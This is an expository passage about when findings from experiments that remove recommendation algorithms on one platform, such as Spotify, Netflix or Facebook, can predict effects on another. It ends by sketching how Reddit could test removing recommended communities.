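A result is most likely to apply to another platform when the effect follows almost directly from what replaces the recommendations. For example, on both Alibaba and Spotify, which sell completely different things, popularity lists concentrated users' attention. Such lists should therefore do the same on most platforms where they replace a good personalised recommender. It also seems reasonable to expect obscure sources to lose more than famous ones wherever people have to remember a source's name to find it.

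People often have to apply a result from one platform to another because they have no other option. Regulators write one rule for many platforms and can't wait for a trial on each. Outsiders can run their own tests, but these are expensive. Stray and colleagues spent over $400,000 on recruitment alone and still could not change what participants saw on their phones.

The three-platform experiment is the best argument for testing each platform separately, because it showed that the same ranking can reduce use on one social network and increase it on another in the same months. Similarity between platforms is therefore a weak basis for predicting engagement. But the experiment made fairly modest changes, and a platform's usual ranking is unlikely to be perfect, so a small change can easily improve it. Removing all personal predictions discards much more information, and in most trials use then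 fell or did not clearly change. It is therefore probably safer to predict the direction of the effect from another platform's results when a platform removes all personal predictions than when it makes a small adjustment.

The size of an effect is much less likely to hold on another platform. Aridor and colleagues are careful to present their Netflix results as informative about improvements to mature recommenders in markets that fit their model's assumptions. A new video service with little data on its users might not fit, even though it looks much like Netflix.

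If Reddit wanted to predict the effect of removing recommended communities from its home feed, the Facebook trial would be a better starting point than the Indian short-video experiment, because users of both Reddit and Facebook have chosen many of their own sources. But Reddit should not assume the effects would be the same size. It could measure what share of reading comes from recommended posts, then hide those posts from a random group for several months to see how much of that reading people make up with other posts.

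Even that test would leave most people who write posts with their usual audience. To also measure how these writers respond, Reddit could remove the recommendations for everyone who mainly uses subreddits in one smaller language, such as Finnish, and compare them with similar language communities. Most people who write in Finnish would then lose the feature, and so would most of their readers.
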